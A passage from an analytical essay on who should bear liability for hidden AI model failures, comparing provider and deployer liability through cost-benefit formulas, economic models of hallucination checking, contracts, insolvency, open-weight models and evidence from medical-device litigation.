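Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. Often both parties can reduce the risk, and in those cases both should. For example, a provider can make dosing errors rarer, and a clinic can also set a dose limit.

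In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test that suits hidden failures better. A court would ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court would not have to decide what the right precaution was, which is hard when nobody outside the provider knows how the model fails.

### When checking pays

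Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, and *c* the cost of each check. For a deployer that bears the whole loss, checking pays if

$$c < p \times d \times H$$

This is Learned Hand's formula with an added term for the share of errors a check catches. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, each wrong output causes €50,000 of harm, and checking an output costs €100. The expected loss is €500 per output, so a check must catch at least 20% of errors to cover its cost. A check that catches 80% prevents €400 of loss, while one that catches 10% prevents only €50.

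If the only available check catches 10% of failures, a liable deployer has to respond in some way other than checking. If each output is worth €300 to the deployer, it should stop using the tool, because it would lose an average of €200 per output. If each is worth €700, it will keep using the tool and set money aside or buy insurance. Stopping avoids the harm, but in either case nobody finds the failure, and the model keeps making the same error for other customers.

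Using the tool less can also hurt the people the liability rule was meant to protect. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who is liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. The doctor may respond by using it less for those patients, even when it would have helped them. As liability rises, the doctor can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and back to overusing it, depending on how the AI company redesigns the tool in response.

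The formula also assumes that every failure leads to a claim. If injured people trace only one failure in five back to the deployer, its expected liability falls from €500 to €100 per output, and even the 80% check saves it only €80. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe correcting for this by multiplying damages by the inverse of the share of victims who are compensated, here by five. American punitive damages could do this in principle, but courts generally reserve them for outrageous conduct, and European courts seldom award them.

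### A model of hidden accuracy

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the company that develops an AI system or the expert who uses it, such as a doctor, architect or lawyer, should pay for harm to third parties. The expert chooses between a safe course, which earns her nothing extra, and a risky one, which earns a profit but injures somebody if circumstances turn out to be bad. The AI system recommends the correct course when it is reliable, but picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, when it hallucinates.

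The AI company and the expert both know how good the technology is in general, but only the company knows how much it has spent on making its system more accurate. The expert sees the price and decides whether to buy. If she buys, she receives a recommendation, which she can pay to check. A check never raises a false alarm, but it misses some hallucinations, so she cannot be certain the recommendation is sound when the check finds nothing. If she then causes harm, her reputation suffers regardless of who pays the damages.

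If the expert is liable, she makes the best choices for society about checking and taking risks, given the system she has. But the company invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the company is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than is ideal. The expert then becomes less careful, because following a favourable recommendation shifts the damages to the company.

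Concern for her reputation limits how careless a deployer becomes. If she cares little about it, she never checks the tool. If she cares a lot, she may check even when the company would pay for failures, sometimes more than is worthwhile. She may also refuse to use the tool because she knows she would not check it and fears the harm to her reputation.

The main result is that making the expert liable can be better overall only if it leads her to check. Otherwise it gives up the company's investment without any benefit. A liable company that foresees reckless use can deter it by setting a price she will not pay, so deterring such use is not a separate reason to make her liable.

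In the paper's example, a risky course of action earns the expert 4 units. In bad circumstances, which occur 30% of the time, the injured person loses 20 units and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, the model's formulas give the following results.

| How often the system is reliable before any extra investment | What a liable expert does | Which rule produces more total profit |
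|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Does not use it | Neither, since nobody uses it |
| 14% to 65% | Checks favourable recommendations | Expert pays |
| 65% to 89% | Checks favourable recommendations | AI company pays |
| Above 89% | Follows them without checking | AI company pays |

A system that is reliable 65% of the time recommends the right course about 82% of the time, because half of its hallucinations are right by luck. A liable expert would still check when reliability is between 65% and 89%, but the company's investment is worth more than her checks. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

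The quality of the check matters just as much. If it catches fewer than about 11% of hallucinations and everything else stays the same, the expert never checks, regardless of how reliable the system is. Making her liable then no longer has any advantage. A deployer that cannot detect a failure is in the same position.

The result depends most on the assumption that buyers cannot see what the company has invested. If they could, the result would reverse. The company could charge for accuracy, so making the expert liable would produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Trustworthy published error rates would therefore strengthen the case for deployer liability. The model also assumes that there is a single seller, that both parties can pay in full, and that no contract moves the loss between them.

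It also includes only one sale, so the company has no future customers to lose. Real providers compete on accuracy and spend heavily on it, even though their contracts disclaim liability. The prediction of "no investment" is therefore too strong for accuracy in general, but it is more plausible for errors that customers never notice, since those don't reduce the provider's sales.

### Making deployers pay

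The case for deployer liability starts from the deployer's choice to use the system. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that people who choose to rely on an AI agent expect to benefit and can decide how far to trust it. If they bear their own losses, they will rely on it less where it performs badly. Developers then mainly need a reason to inform these users, who will choose better products themselves.

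Deployers can also often limit the damage from failures they cannot find. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. It suggests making developers responsible mainly for the first and deployers for the second, and it argues that companies spend too much on improving models and too little on controls where people use them. Tarnholt may be unable to recognise a wrong corrosion limit, but it can have an engineer use a second method to calculate the few figures that a client's safety depends on.

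Herbosch's argument works only if deployers know the risks. Herbosch concedes that developers who cannot fully predict a system's behaviour cannot fully inform deployers about it, and favours strict liability for developers of highly complex applications such as self-driving cars.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that deployers check too little because everyone benefits from the better tools and shared knowledge that checking produces, while each deployer pays for its own checks. Suppose Tarnholt could spend €20,000 to find out that its assistant misstates corrosion limits for certain alloys. The discovery would save the integrator's 100 customers €5,000 each, or €500,000 in total, but Tarnholt would not check because it considers only its own €5,000 saving.

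### Making providers pay

If the provider bore those losses, it would count the whole €500,000 and run the €20,000 test. It could then fix the fault once for everyone and spread the cost through its prices.

Shavell's analysis also supports *strict* provider liability. Under negligence law, a court can penalise only the omissions it can identify, and it may never learn that an engineer ignored an odd test result. A strictly liable provider pays for the harm whether or not the court finds an omission, so it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The court also does not have to decide how much testing was enough.

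Strict liability also gives providers a better reason to investigate. Where liability depends on fault, a documented defect can become evidence against the company that found it. The duty to disclose known failure modes likewise gives providers a reason not to look. A strictly liable provider owes ordinary damages whether or not it knew about a defect, so finding the defect early can save it money.

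One objection is that provider liability may change prices without making anything safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which a provider charges other companies for each unit of text they process with its model. In this market, making the provider liable for accidents raises its fees but leaves safety investment and everyone's profits unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on. The objection is serious where safety depends mainly on the companies that build products on the model. It is less persuasive for a hidden fault in the model itself, because a provider that removes the fault owes less in damages and can keep at least part of the saving.

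Provider liability is meant to shrink the supply of AI somewhat, though others fear this effect. If the price of each output rose by the €500 of expected harm, customers would stop buying outputs worth only €300 to them, and society would be better off. By contrast, Shavell shows that under a negligence rule the price leaves out the harm that even careful companies cause, so third parties bear it and customers buy too much.

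The shrinkage could go too far if providers had to charge the same price for casual and dangerous uses, or if much of the benefit went to people who do not pay for the tool. A provider that must pay for every misdiagnosis but earns little from the lives its tool saves may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. Herbosch counts such spillover benefits among the few features of AI that may justify changing ordinary tort rules.

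### Why bargaining does not settle it

Companies can often shift a loss by contract, so the legal rule would matter much less if they bargained well. Tarnholt would then buy protection from the integrator whenever the integrator could bear the risk more cheaply. Herbosch doubts that such bargaining works for AI, because experiments have not supported the theory behind it and AI systems are so unpredictable.

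Suppose the true chance of a €2 million error is 2% a year, so the expected loss is €40,000. After a clean test, Tarnholt believes the chance is 0.5% and the expected loss €10,000. The integrator offers full cover for €45,000, and Tarnholt refuses. As Shavell explains, buyers who underestimate a risk tend to turn down warranties and buy too much of the product. The integrator may know that Tarnholt is wrong, but it has little reason to say so if it would lose the sale by doing so.

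A warranty can also reveal what the seller knows. An integrator whose real risk was 0.5% could offer the same cover for €12,000 and make a profit, while one with a 2% risk would lose €28,000 a year on average. Tarnholt would therefore learn more from a cheap warranty than from a long list of benchmark scores. Few sellers offer one, but they may fear that the customers with the most dangerous uses would buy first, so the lack of a warranty does not prove that a product is bad.

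### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a company that cannot afford the damages. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that such a company takes too little care, because it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose an integrator has €400,000, and there is a 1% chance that an error in its product will cause a €2 million loss. A €5,000 check that catches 80% of such errors would prevent €16,000 of expected loss but save the integrator only €3,200, so the integrator would skip it.

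De Chiara and colleagues cite an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which it may be desirable to make manufacturers pay whatever damages users cannot. Joint and several liability works similarly, because a victim can collect the full amount from any liable party. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that high-risk providers of AI agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Insurance provides money for compensation, but it encourages a company to check for failures only if the premium or terms depend on how carefully the company checks. Insurers may also refuse to cover faults that affect thousands of customers at once.

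Small deployers pay more per output for the same test. A €30,000 test costs €60 per output for a consultancy that produces 500 outputs, but 6 cents per output for a bank that produces 500,000. Requiring both to run the test favours the bank, but excusing the consultancy leaves its clients less protected. Small deployers could share the cost by buying tests together, or the integrator could run them for all its customers.

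### Models that anyone can download

The case for provider liability is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the provider charges nothing, it cannot spread the cost of liability among users through its price. It also cannot recall or repair copies on other people's computers. A company that downloads the model can test it as often as it likes and keep the same version running, although it usually cannot search the training data. Outsiders can also look for faults and publish them.

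These differences support putting more of the liability on the company that builds a paid product from the free model, as EU product liability law does when the model's release was non-commercial. That company can then weigh the price of a hosted model, whose provider takes responsibility for it, against the risk of a free one. If nobody were liable for free models, customers might switch to them simply because the price didn't include the cost of the harm they cause.

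### Dividing the loss

When both sides can reduce the risk, dividing the loss between them seems natural. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible to regulators, but also divide responsibility among the companies according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. *Delegation Rights* would similarly make an agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope and for missing logs, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning.

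Schäfer and Schönenberger show that under a fixed split, where each side's share of a loss does not depend on what it did, both sides take too little care. If Tarnholt always pays half of any loss, the check that prevents €400 of expected loss saves Tarnholt only €200. Tarnholt will skip the check if it costs €250, even though the check is worthwhile. The provider has the same reason to skip worthwhile tests.

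Dividing liability by fault, as Colorado's statute on automated decisions does, avoids this problem. But if neither company was at fault, a negligence rule leaves the loss with the injured person. A better rule for hidden failures would make the provider strictly liable unless the deployer had skipped a reasonable check. Shavell shows that this type of rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care if courts correctly identify what is reasonable.

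Much therefore depends on what counts as a reasonable check. De Chiara and colleagues examine a rule under which the expert pays unless she checked, in which case the AI company pays. The rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to escape liability. For low-risk work, checking only to escape liability becomes more likely as the check gets worse at finding hallucinations, because a check that finds nothing shifts the damages to the company. Once the system is accurate enough that the expert stops checking, the company is no longer liable and stops investing.

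Courts could avoid much of this by expecting a check only where $c < p \times d \times H$. In the earlier example, the deployer would be liable for skipping a check that caught 80% of failures, but the provider would remain liable if the only available check caught 10%. The court would need estimates of all four quantities, and the provider would hold much of the evidence about *p*. Shavell's analysis suggests that deployers who cannot predict a court's estimates will often take excessive care to avoid liability.

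A deployer may also escape liability for skipping a check that catches fewer than half of errors. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it probably caused the harm, which means a chance above 50%. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues caught about a third of the faulty drafts. In the example, a check of that quality costs €100 and prevents about €167 of expected loss, so it is worthwhile. But a deployer that skipped it could argue that the check would probably have missed the error anyway. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. The deployer would then owe a third of €50,000 whenever an error got through, or about €167 per unchecked output on average, which equals the expected loss the check would have prevented.

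Any division of liability costs money to apply. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive. For a small loss, arguing about the shares could easily cost more than the loss.

### Whether liability has changed behaviour

No published study appears to have measured whether liability has made AI providers test more or disclose more. The closest evidence comes from providers' voluntary promises. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a copyright indemnity like Microsoft's can commit the provider to preventing infringement. But providers were already facing copyright lawsuits over training, so they may have added their filters anyway. ElevenLabs ran tests to get insurance, which shows that an insurer can demand testing, but not that the testing reduced losses.

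Medical devices offer better evidence, though it is mixed. Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that American laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were followed by fewer medical device patents, especially in fields where patients sue most often. Liability had apparently led doctors and hospitals to demand better devices. This is encouraging for deployer liability, but patents don't measure safety, and a hospital can probably judge a device more easily than Tarnholt can judge a model.

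Their 2022 study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examined suppliers further up the supply chain. After the maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of new implants fell sharply. Congress protected such suppliers in 1998. A model provider facing claims for a bankrupt integrator's product might similarly refuse to serve hospitals. But DuPont had supplied a general-purpose material that another company put to a dangerous use, whereas when a language model invents a dose, the failure is in the model itself.

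There is little evidence on how to divide liability. Schäfer and Schönenberger cite a 1989 study by White, which found that a rule denying any compensation to careless victims gave better incentives to avoid accidents than one that divided the loss. This is a reason not to assume that proportional shares work best. However, the victims in such cases could have protected themselves, while a patient who receives a wrong dose often cannot.

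Liability can also discourage companies from sharing what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an attack, and keep the technical findings secret to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from those findings. The paper recommends disclosure duties and a government database that accepts anonymous reports. Strict liability would remove part of the reason for secrecy, since claimants would no longer need to prove negligence. But a company might still hide a fault if publishing it would show more people that they had a claim.
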